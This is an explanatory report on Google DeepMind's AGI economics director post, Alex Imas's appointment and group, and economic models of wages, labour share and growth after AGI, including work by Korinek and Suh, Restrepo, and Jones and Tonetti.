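# Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Economist: the job, the appointment and the study of post-AGI economies

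## What job did Google DeepMind advertise, and what is a post-AGI economy?

In January 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, advertised in London for a Chief AGI Economist to study how economies could work once machines match or exceed human abilities. By the end of the month it had changed the title to Director AGI Economics. The economist Alex Imas now holds the post.

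### AGI and its disputed definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across a broad range of tasks. A program that beats every human player at Go but can do nothing else is not AGI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and is now its chief AGI scientist, helped to popularise the term. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an episode of the company's podcast, he distinguished two levels, minimal and full AGI. Minimal AGI can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole span of human thought, including the work of the rare person who writes a great symphony or finds a new theory in physics. Both levels concern only thinking, so a system could reach either and still be unable to lay bricks. This matters for economics because much paid work is physical.

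Legg also has a two-stage test for AGI in mind. A machine would first attempt a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which he knows how well people typically do, and it would fail if it fell short on any one of them. If it passed, a team of people would have a month or two, and permission to look inside the machine, to find a mental task that people typically manage and it does not. If they found none, Legg would accept that for most practical purposes AGI had arrived. This is a demanding standard, since a single gap is enough to fail, and a system could be worth a great deal to employers long before it passed.

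Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans across the same broad range. It is unclear how far AI must exceed them to qualify. Legg said on the podcast that every definition of ASI he has come up with has had significant problems.

AGI has sometimes been defined by profit rather than by the ability to think. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* (April 2025) described a 2023 document in which, according to The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate up to $100 billion in profit. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at DeepMind's London office, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) accepted that very powerful AI is possible but was not convinced that AGI is a well-defined concept. He saw a continuum where others see a discrete point. If he is right, "post-AGI" is a matter of degree,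 and an economist would do better to ask how much of the work machines do, and how cheaply, than whether AGI has arrived.

*The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) moves closer to that view. It sets thresholds such as minimal AGI according to how each one transforms the economy, as Imas explained in a note announcing the essay. This was a shift for Legg, who had preferred on the podcast to think of AGI as the moment in history when machines can do the mental things that people typically do, and had said that reaching it would not necessarily revolutionise the world. Under that earlier definition, AGI could exist while the economy carried on much as before, which is hardly possible under the newer one because economic change is part of what the term means. Readers can easily misread forecasts of when AGI will come and what it will do to jobs if they don't know which definition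 the forecaster is using.

### Why wages are the natural worry

A post-AGI economy is one in which AGI exists and firms use it widely in production. Wide use matters because a system that stays in a laboratory doesn't change anyone's pay. Firms have to buy it, reorganize their work around it and find it cheaper than the people they already employ. In October 2026, Imas wrote that the abilities of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had grown exponentially while the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged".

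Whether AI is cheaper than people depends largely on the cost of compute, the computing power needed to train or run an AI system. Economists model compute as an input with a price, like steel or electricity. Suppose a person and a machine do a job equally well, and the person costs £20 an hour. The firm keeps the person if the compute to run the machine costs £50 an hour, but has a strong reason to switch to the machine if it costs £2 an hour.

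The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people as payment for work. The rest goes to owners as profits, rent and interest. Total pay is the labour share multiplied by national income. In a made-up economy that produces 100, a labour share of 60% gives workers 60. If AI doubles output to 200 and the labour share falls to 40%, workers receive 80, which is a smaller part of the total but more than they had. If the share falls to 30%, they still receive 60. If it falls to 20%, they receive 40 and are poorer, even though output has doubled. Total pay falls whenever the labour share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows.

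Most households live mainly on their wages and own too little for profits and rents to replace them. If wages fell, an economy could produce more of nearly everything and still leave most people with less to spend, unless they received part of the gains in some other way. Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast that the present arrangement, in which people give mental and physical labour in return for access to resources, may stop working as it does now. A DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers disruption ranging from mild shocks to what its abstract calls a "theoretical post-labour asymptote", a limit at which human work has almost no economic role.

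Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, usually puts more weight on the upside. The news site Storyboard18 reported that he has spoken of "radical abundance" after AGI, but has also warned that AGI could destabilise existing systems and that economists need to think about what it would mean for money, capitalism and even the idea of a company. An economy could produce much more and still pay workers less, because total output doesn't determine who receives it. The definition of AGI doesn't settle which of the cases in the example would come true. That depends on what stays scarce and who owns it, which DeepMind wanted an economist to study.

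### The work in the advert

Google DeepMind's *Director AGI Economics* (2026), posted on 28 January, is the fullest early copy of the job advertisement under its final title. In it, the company called the economy one of the "most critical and least understood" questions about a world after AGI. It wanted someone to start a line of research on the subject and decide what it should cover.

The agenda was to go "beyond near-term impacts", so questions such as whether chatbots make call-centre staff faster, or how many young programmers found work last year, would be secondary. The director would do foundational research on the long run and question existing assumptions about scarcity, wealth and distribution. Economics textbooks start from the fact that resources are limited, and skilled human work has always been one of the scarce ones. If machines could provide most of that work cheaply, other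 things would be scarce instead, perhaps land, energy or compute, and their owners would be well placed to collect the income.

Google DeepMind also asked for economic simulations, including agent-based models. In these models, many separate decision-makers, such as households, firms or AI systems, follow rules or learn from experience, and their interactions produce results for the whole economy. Nobody has data from a post-AGI economy, so researchers have to study one through theory, simulation or analogy with the past.

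Applicants needed a PhD in economics or a related field, or equivalent practical experience. They also needed deep expertise in at least one of five areas: economic modelling, agent-based simulation, public choice theory, institutional economics and economic forecasting. Public choice theory applies economists' assumptions about self-interest to voters, politicians and officials. Institutional economics studies the laws, customs and organisations within which markets operate. Both fit the advert's description of the subject as the distribution of "power and resources", which includes politics as well as income. Labour economics, which studies jobs and wages, is not listed, although "economic modelling" is broad enough to include almost any economist. The company also wanted a strong interest in AI and a proven ability to lead independent research. Programming skills and experience with policymakers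 were advantages but not requirements.

The research was meant to inform DeepMind's own strategy, with findings going to senior people inside the company, and to contribute through publications to a "global conversation" about a prosperous and equitable future. These purposes can conflict, because a finding that is useful to the public may be awkward for a company that sells AI. The advert does not specify who decides what the economist may publish.

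Outside the company, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) told qualified readers of *AI #153*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, that the role looked high-impact, but that DeepMind could easily end up with "someone who profoundly does not get it". Mowshowitz gave no argument for this, but an economist could meet every formal requirement in the advert and still treat AGI as one more useful technology. The programme would then drift back towards the near-term questions it was meant to leave behind.

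### From research scientist to director

DeepMind first advertised for someone to work on the world after AGI in April 2025, before the January headlines and for a different position. The advert for a *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, with a deadline of 23 April, called for a doctorate in computer science, mathematics, applied statistics or machine learning, or similar experience in industry. It also called for experience with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Economics was one possible focus, alongside law, health, education, machine consciousness and the path from AGI to ASI. 404 Media was suspicious of the advert and repeated critics' view that talk of AGI is useful marketing which distracts from the harm that existing AI systems do. Published research is better evidence for or against that view than an advert, which costs a company very little to post.

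By September, Google DeepMind was advertising a separate job for an economist. Its *Senior AI Economist* advert had a deadline of 16 September, and the company later reissued it with a deadline of 31 October. It was still advertising for a senior AI economist in November, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). Storyboard18 noted that Google declined to comment when Business Insider asked about the listing. Anthropic, a rival AI company, was also recruiting people to study the effects of AI on jobs and growth.

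The title Chief AGI Economist was in use by 23 January 2026, the date of both the Business Today report and a job-board listing, DeepMind's *Chief AGI Economist* (2026). A copy of Google DeepMind's *Chief agi economist* is dated 26 January, and two days later the advert was up as Director AGI Economics, with applications due by 2 February. On 9 February, one job board's copy, Google DeepMind's *Director agi economics*, had the new title at the top of the page and "Chief AGI Economist" in the text below. Another board's copy, Google DeepMind's *Director AGI Economics*, kept the old title in its web address, which suggests that the company renamed a live listing rather than opening a second job. A copy of the *Director AGI Economics* advert from 7 March, after the deadline, has no closing date. None of the versions includes a salary or a reason for the new title. In July, Jacobs and Imas (2026),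 in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute that shares its title with the paper on policy, gave Imas's position as Director of AGI Economics, with "of" added.

Apart from titles and deadlines, the adverts changed very little between September and March. The senior economist and director adverts use almost the same words for the agenda, the simulations, the questions about scarcity and the qualifications. Even the senior economist was to "lead a new area of research". The only substantial addition was a duty to build and manage a research team, which is absent from the autumn versions but present by 26 January. The January advert was therefore less of a departure than the coverage suggested, because DeepMind had settled on the questions months before.

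Legg's own call for applicants suggests the same. In a post on X, he wrote that AGI was "now on the horizon" and would deeply transform many things, including the economy. He wanted a senior economist, "reporting directly to me", to lead a small team on post-AGI economics, according to telecomlive.in's *Google DeepMind co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg shares hiring post*. He probably published the post on 22 January, but the only source for that date is *DeepMind AGI Economist Role Signals Post-Scarcity Planning*, a page from the training company AI CERTs that may be partly machine-written. The autumn adverts had also used the word "senior", but the job now included leading a team. The adverts had not mentioned reporting to Legg, the company's chief AGI scientist.

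When asked what "on the horizon" meant, Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, Eseandre Mordi reported on the website AIgazine. He had made the same forecast on the podcast in December, when he also predicted full AGI within a decade. By Legg's forecast, an economist who started in 2026 would have about two years before the chance of minimal AGI reached 50%, and perhaps several more before machines could match the best human minds.

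## Who was appointed, and where does the group sit?

On 8 May 2026 Alex Imas, a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, announced on X that he had joined Google DeepMind as Director of AGI Economics. He joined Shane Legg's team, according to Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026), which matches the reporting line in Legg's January call for applicants. Imas kept his Chicago affiliation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him in a June interview as both a director at DeepMind and a professor at Chicago, and a paper from the end of October lists both affiliations.

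### A behavioural economist

Behavioural economists study how people make decisions, including the mistakes and preferences that simpler economic models leave out. Imas has worked mainly on choice under uncertainty, discrimination and how people learn from information. One of his 2023 papers is about the rules of thumb that professional investors use when they buy and sell, and another is about people's taste for things that others cannot have. His Chicago Booth profile, *Alex Imas*, also lists a working paper on why people under-report their use of AI. He and Richard Thaler, who won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote *The Winner's Curse*, a book on behavioural economics listed on Penguin's author page, *Alex O. Imas*.

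He comes from Bender in Moldova and took his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego. He taught at Carnegie Mellon University before moving to Chicago, where his chair covers behavioural science, economics and applied AI. Before graduate school he helped to found a start-up. He shares several patents on uses of EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain, including one on monitoring attention and productivity.

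Imas's background only partly matched the job advert. DeepMind did not list behavioural economics among its five areas of expertise, although his theoretical work counts as economic modelling. His Chicago profile lists experiments, analysis of existing data and theory as his methods, but not the large simulations that DeepMind wanted. DeepMind also described the subject as the distribution of power as well as resources, yet Imas told Patel in June that neither his own models nor those of his fellow guest, Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch, contained any political economy. He still considered politics important. In the same answer he cited an observation by Andy Hall, who had written about the politics of AGI, that a rise of two percentage points in unemployment can change the political climate completely.

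A behavioural economist can add a better account of what people want. Imas complained to Patel that many economic models take demand almost as given and never examine the psychology behind it. That gap matters more after AGI, because if machines can make nearly everything cheaply, wages will depend partly on whether buyers still pay extra for a person's involvement. Economists can't learn that from better data about the machines.

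Imas and his co-workers had already run an experiment on the point. They asked people how much they would pay for an art print, with real money at stake, and told some that an artist had made it and others that an AI had. When only one copy existed, people valued the human print much more highly than the AI print. When there were 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human print but about the same for the AI print. Imas reads this as a sign that buyers of the single human print were paying for a connection with the artist, which mass production weakens, and that they already regard AI work as a commodity. An art print is a favourable case because people often care who made a picture. The result is weak evidence of what they would pay for a human accountant, and Imas said that the subject needs much more research.

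He develops such ideas in the newsletter *Ghosts of Electricity*. Its essay "What Will Be Scarce?" suggests that if AI makes many goods cheap, scarcity could move to what Imas calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having taken part. In a summary of Imas's work, Antoine Buteau lists teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality among the examples, and says Imas offers this as a way to think about the future, not as a measured certainty. Imas is also interested in AI agents that act for people in markets, and he talked with Benzel and Fradkin, the hosts of the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, about how such agents might bargain.

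### Scenarios instead of forecasts

The programme Imas announced in May was to cover work, the distribution of wealth, how institutions adapt and what AI agents do in markets. Blockchain.News also reported a plan to build models for reasoning about radically different economic futures. Most of this follows the January advert, but labour markets are more prominent, since the advert did not list labour economics among the kinds of expertise sought.

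Imas told Patel that economists have been "famously terrible at forecasting", and he doubted that one economist's forecast is worth much. He gave the example of David Ricardo, who worried in the early nineteenth century that machines would take over the jobs of his day and leave people unemployed. Machines did take over those jobs, but goods became cheaper and people spent the money they saved on services, which created new jobs. Imas used the story to show how an economist can be right about the technology and wrong about employment, not to predict that the same will happen with AI.

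Imas prefers to start with a possible outcome and work backwards. An economist might suppose that the labour share has fallen to zero, then write down a model in which that could happen and work out what would have to be scarce and what plentiful. The economist would then do the same for a world where the labour share has not moved. Comparing the models shows which facts would distinguish the two futures, and so which data to collect now. For the relational sector, researchers could offer people two versions of a medical service, one fully automated and one in which a doctor still delivers the diagnosis, and measure how much more they would pay for the doctor. Hardly anyone has such figures. Imas called for a "Manhattan Project for data" and complained that O*NET, the American database of the tasks that make up each job, is low in quality and rarely updated.

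Scenarios are a sensible way to study an economy that does not exist yet, but they are much harder to refute than forecasts because they only describe what would follow if certain assumptions held. This will make it harder for outsiders to judge how well the group is doing. The data that Imas wants would help, since they could at least rule out some scenarios.

Zvi Mowshowitz feared that DeepMind would hire somebody who did not grasp what AGI could mean. Imas probably does grasp it, since he has spent time on the possibility that labour's share of income falls to zero. He is also open to milder outcomes, and told Patel that full employment is one of the scenarios worth mapping.

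### Colleagues and neighbours

Two other economists at Google DeepMind have written with Imas. One, Andrew Koh, is also affiliated with Columbia University. Koh had written a blog post with Andrey Fradkin and Brian Jabarian on economists' forecasts for the labour market, and Imas praised the post in the June interview. The three found disagreement in every direction and recommended prediction markets, which combine many people's judgements through betting. Koh and Imas therefore seem to have both distrusted individual forecasts before they published together. In a note of 5 November, Imas described their work with Legg as coming from "our group".

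Julian Jacobs, whose title is Economist and Research Scientist, has co-written work on economic policy with Imas. Jacobs also contributed to a series of essays on a social contract for the age of AGI, along with the economist Anton Korinek and DeepMind's Iason Gabriel. Jacobs's title does not specify a team, so Jacobs's membership in the group is less clear than Koh's, and Jacobs may simply be a colleague who works with its director.

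Legg, to whom the group reports, is also the third author of its main theoretical paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), on which Imas and Koh are the lead authors. His involvement gives the economists a scientist who knows the technology well. It also gives the person who oversees the research a stake in its conclusions, which affects how far readers can rely on it.

Others at the company study related questions. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher, took up a new post as "Philosopher" in the same month that Imas announced his move. Shevlin works on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI, according to *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* in Varsity, the university's student newspaper. DeepMind's April 2025 advert for a post-AGI research scientist, which 404 Media covered, had included both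 economics and machine consciousness, and thirteen months later the company had a specialist for each.

Imas's group is not the only one at DeepMind working on the economics of AGI. Levine (2026), writing in July after three weeks at DeepMind, described research on how very powerful AI would affect lower- and middle-income countries. Levine works in a team under Iason Gabriel, and wrote that AGI is hard to write about because it "can break a lot of economics". The split between the teams could matter if each studies its own part of the world economy and neither studies the links between them, since a decision about where AI profits should go looks different to a country with no AI companies to tax.

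### The DeepMind Institute

Most readers will meet the group's work through the DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026. The Institute publishes essays and is not a research department. Its three directors are Legg, also its managing editor; Demis Hassabis, now the chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet; and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. Researchers from DeepMind, the rest of Google and outside can all publish there, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Institute aims to make complex research accessible to the public and to show a range of opinion. In the introductory essay, the directors warned that contributors "will not always agree" and would probably change their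 minds.

By the end of October the Institute had published eleven essays, including the introduction. They range well beyond economics. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued for keeping AI models' written reasoning open to inspection, and Stephen Cave argued for a cautious utopianism. Hassabis contributed a proposal, first posted on X, for testing the most advanced models. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) come close to the economists' own subject in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, where they suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model. The economists also treat AI agents' ability to work together as central, but they ask how it would affect firms and wages.

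The essays do not all define AGI the same way. In their introduction, the directors defined it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, and expected the remaining gaps in today's systems to close soon. The economists set a lower threshold for minimal AGI. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a system reaches it by matching an average individual in both skill at tasks and ability to work with others. AI systems could therefore meet the economists' definition some time before they met the directors' definition.

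A disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute's home page describes its pieces as "conversation starters" that reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". Google has therefore not endorsed the policies that Imas and Jacobs recommend there. This gives staff some freedom to write things that the company would not. All three directors have also written for the platform they run. Two of them, Hassabis and Manyika, speak for the company elsewhere, so their own views are harder to separate from Google's.

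### What the group has published

Imas and his co-authors have released two pieces of work, each as a short essay and a fuller paper:

- 9 July 2026: *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay in which Jacobs and Imas assess eleven policies.
- Undated: a working paper with the same title, in which Jacobs and Imas assess twenty-four policies.
- 29 October 2026: *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay by Imas and colleagues on how and when AGI would transform the economy.
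- 31 October 2026: *Organizing Intelligence*, in which Imas and colleagues set out the formal model behind that essay.

The July date comes from the policy essay's web page, but the Institute did not open until September, and the essay was among its launch publications. Jacobs and Imas had probably finished a version long before the public could read it. If so, the work was well under way within two months of the announcement of Imas's appointment, and some of it may have begun before he arrived. Imas called *The Economics of Intelligence* "the first in a series of projects from our group", which suggests he counts the policy work separately.

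### What the company has not disclosed

Google DeepMind has not published the group's headcount or budget. The January advert made the director responsible for building a team, but only a few names are public: Imas, Koh, probably Jacobs, and Pedro Aldighieri, whom Imas and colleagues thank for research assistance. Headcount may be a poor guide to how much the group can do. AI systems helped with the mathematical arguments in *Organizing Intelligence*, and Jacobs and Imas used an automated method with several AI agents to evaluate policies.

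It is also unknown whether the research has changed anything the company does. The advert promised that findings would go to senior people and inform strategy. *Organizing Intelligence* says its research is intended only for academic discussion and does not represent Google's forecasts or product plans, though a paper could still influence an executive without being company policy. Legg, as a co-author, knows the work in detail, but Google DeepMind has not publicly attributed any decision about products, prices or model releases to it.

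## What does economic theory say about wages, growth and scarcity after AGI?

Most theories of pay after AGI are based on a version of the task model, which treats production as a list of tasks, some of which machines can do. Economists have used versions of this model since the late 1990s. Imas and his co-authors included it as a special case in their model of firms made of people and AI.

### Production as a list of tasks

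A restaurant needs people to cook, serve and wash up, and doubling the number of waiters helps little if nobody cooks. Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one task can make up for another. When it is below one, the tasks are complements, like those in the restaurant, and plenty of one cannot make up for a severe shortage of another.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) applies this to a whole economy. Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can perform, which is stricter than requiring only a broad range of them. The tasks in their model are much smaller than the ones in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, decoding a student's question and reading faces. Each task has a level of complexity, which they suggest measuring by the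 computation a machine needs to do it. Only people can do tasks above a certain level of complexity, while either people or machines can do the rest. That threshold rises as computing improves.

Automating one more task affects wages in two opposing ways. The productivity effect pushes wages up because machines are plentiful, so using them for the task raises output and gives workers in other tasks more to combine their work with, which makes them more valuable. The displacement effect pushes wages down because the people who used to do the task move into the remaining ones, which reduces the value of an extra worker there.

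The table below applies Korinek and Suh's formula to a made-up economy with equal amounts of machine and human labour and an elasticity of 0.5. Output and the wage both start at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.60 | 1.44 | 90% |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 29% of tasks. It then falls, while output keeps rising until machines can do half. Past that point, there are too few machines for further automation to matter. People and machines do some of the same work equally well, so they earn the same, and the wage is back at its starting level.

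The fall in wages can be much steeper. When Korinek and Suh assume machines are ten times as plentiful as people and set the elasticity at 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Automation's effect on wages during the rise would give no warning of the fall.

### The race between automation and investment

The table holds the number of machines fixed. In practice, firms and households would respond to automation by investing in more machines, which would make people scarcer relative to machines and raise wages. Wages then depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

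Korinek and Suh solve this for an economy in which the same fraction of the remaining human-only tasks is automated every year. With the parameters in their simulations, the formulas give thresholds of 9% and 18% a year. Below 9%, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up, and wages fall until a person earns no more than a machine. These percentages depend on parameters chosen for illustration, so they don't show how much automation a real economy could absorb.

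Their simulations start from an economy in which machines already do about 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income. In the "business-as-usual" run, 1% of the remaining human tasks are automated each year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages grow almost as fast. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth run, AI takes over a large block of work quickly but leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages also collapse in this run, but they start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

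In the long run, wages depend on whether there is a limit to how complex a task people can do. The brain's finite computing capacity suggests that there is. In that case machines eventually reach the limit, and wages collapse however much households save. If there is no limit, and enough human work is very complex, wages can rise forever. But AGI as Korinek and Suh define it never arrives in that economy, because there are always some tasks that machines can't do.

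Low pay need not be permanent even when machines can do everything. Wages fall to a level that depends on the general state of technology, and that level rises if AI speeds up research as well as production. Average wages also leave out differences between workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everyone else's wage equals the return on a machine.

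### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of useful work. This includes physical work, and he counts the energy to run machines as part of compute where necessary. AGI then makes it possible to automate everything, but doing so may not be worthwhile, because compute used to replace a cook can't be used for anything else.

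He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without its price soaring. He suggests crafts, hospitality and design, and perhaps academic economics. Compute eventually does at least part of every bottleneck task. If people alone did one of these tasks, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and moving compute into it would become profitable.

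This puts a ceiling on wages. In a made-up example, reproducing an hour of a translator's work takes 10 units of compute, and each unit could earn £3 elsewhere. If the translator asks for £35, the employer will save money by renting the compute for £30. At £25 the translator costs less than the compute, and if machines already do some of the translating, other employers will bid the wage up towards £30. People in supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than their own ceiling, and those low wages are why employers don't automate it.

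The labour share follows from the same reasoning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all the workers in an economy can do the same work as 100 units of compute, and that each unit of compute produces 1 unit of output. With 100 units of actual compute, output is 200 and workers receive half. With 900 units, output is 1,000 and they receive a tenth. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and they receive a hundredth. Workers' total pay stays at 100 throughout, so all the growth goes to the owners of compute.

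Going by the numbers in Restrepo's chapter, this could take a while. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, while there are billions of people. He cites an estimate that compute could one day reach 10^54. The comparison with brains holds only if a machine needs as many operations as a brain to do the same job, and for much office work it may need far fewer.

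In Restrepo's formula, the ceiling on a worker's wage depends on how much compute is needed to replace the worker and what that compute could produce elsewhere. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed but make each unit more productive, so if the compute needed for every job halves, the ceiling stays the same. It falls when machines improve at that worker's job faster than at others.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a representative group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AGI and earn their old pay. This is compatible with a wage collapse because Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no compute at all. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model also end no lower than they would be without automation. Under either result, people could still lose the extra pay they already earn because machines do part of the work. Restrepo's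 argument is weaker if land or energy is scarce too, because the breakaway zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He thinks this problem would be limited, since AGI would help to expand the supply of both.

A common reply to worries about automation is comparative advantage. Two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, so people should always have something to sell, even if machines are better at every task. Restrepo agrees that people could still work for positive wages. But a very large country makes both goods itself and sets the price at which a small one trades. In this analogy, the stock of compute is the large country, so the cost of compute determines how much people's work is worth.

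In *Discussion*, a response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms and call his predictions striking. The conclusions hold for a very wide range of production methods. Their weak point is the premise that enough compute can replace a person in any job, including jobs in which customers want a person.

### Bottlenecks or a growth explosion?

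Economists disagree at least as much about growth. Charles Jones of Stanford starts from the puzzle that a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). He explains this by arguing that production has weak links, like the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up because a seal failed. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives another example, in which a computer can invert a matrix very quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In his account, growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

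Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to American data. They find that machines have improved at given tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve faster. It accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. The March version of the paper still carried a warning that the numbers might change.

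Their projections vary widely by scenario. Coey's critical essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) highlights 4% more output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. According to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by another critic, Bayesian Investor, growth in their fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, more than six times the American norm. The blogger still thinks this is too slow and expects at least 30%, because automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

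Anton Korinek's work with three co-authors points to much faster growth. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, quotes him as saying that full automation of AI research could bring a growth explosion "within as little as three years". The abstract of their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), gives six years. The six-year simulation combines full automation of software research with 5% automation in other sectors. It ends in a singularity, the point at which output in the equations becomes infinite. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the date is better read as the time by which growth would be too fast for the model to describe.

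AI can speed up growth through two feedback loops. Better AI does research that leads to better AI and better chips, and higher output pays for more compute and more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops are stronger than diminishing returns, which set in because ideas get harder to find. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13% of tasks evenly across the economy would make growth explosive, and that 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

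The two sides disagree about what happens when one task becomes plentiful and the rest do not. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution below one, while Davidson and colleagues set it at one for these calculations. In an invented example, AI multiplies by a thousand the supply of a task that accounts for a tenth of the value of production. With an elasticity of one, output roughly doubles and keeps rising with the supply. If the elasticity is 0.5, output rises by 11% and can never rise much further, because the other nine-tenths of production limit it.

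Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter and say that the six-year calculation leaves them out. They argue that an explosion remains possible if machines take over new tasks fast enough. The dispute is then less about how production works than about how fast automation proceeds, and past data are of limited help in predicting that. The three-year and six-year figures are weak forecasts because they omit bottlenecks, which Korinek and his co-authors themselves consider important. But a projection based on the history of automation assumes that machines will keep learning new tasks at roughly the historical pace, and AGI could break that pattern.

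In Restrepo's model, growth is fast but does not explode, even when AI does all the science. Compute grows at a steady rate set outside the model, and output grows at a steady rate higher than that. Output would explode only if compute did. Compute can explode in the model by Korinek and his co-authors because the economy can reinvest its output in compute. How quickly people and machines can build chip factories and power stations therefore matters when weighing the two results.

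Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions whether more AI researchers always mean proportionally faster research progress, since some work has to happen in sequence. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the mathematical point that growth can be extraordinarily fast if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, but it reaches a "singularity", becoming infinite at a particular date, only if the rounds keep getting shorter.

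The dispute about growth is also about wages. If a shortage of human labor still limits production, growth is slower, but employers pay well for that labor because it is scarce. Machines that remove this limit speed up growth but also end the scarcity that kept wages up.

### Another tool, or a substitute for people?

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, the slides for a January talk, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe AI as the latest step in a sequence that runs from hoes to horse-drawn ploughs, tractors and satellite-guided farming. Each step removed jobs, and people found others. People who doubt that AI will break with the past can also point out that very few technologies replace everyone at once.

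*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models that kind of partial replacement with three groups of workers. AI can replace some, such as customer service staff and routine coders, and their wages fall. Others, such as machine learning engineers, help build AI, and their wages rise faster than national income. Doctors, teachers and managers are neither replaced by AI nor involved in building it, and their wages rise in line with national income. If a single company controlled AI, it would restrict supply to keep the price up, which would slow both the losses and the gains.

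The model is useful because it shows that AI need not affect all workers alike. But Jackson and Kanik assume that AI can never learn to do the work of the doctors or engineers in it. The model therefore describes an economy with very capable AI, and would apply to one with AGI only while AGI was too expensive to use in those jobs.

The doubters argue more persuasively from history that new technology creates new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old mental steps. Writing prompts for an AI system is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and trying again, all of which people did long before. A machine that could perform every step could do both the new jobs and the old ones.

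In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) argues that AGI would begin a third economic age. Before industry, land was the scarce input, and population grew until most people earned just enough to survive. In the industrial age, people could add machines much faster than workers, so labour became the scarce input, and wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold along with output. AGI would let people increase the supply of labour by building more machines. On this view, high wages are a product of the industrial age and need not continue.

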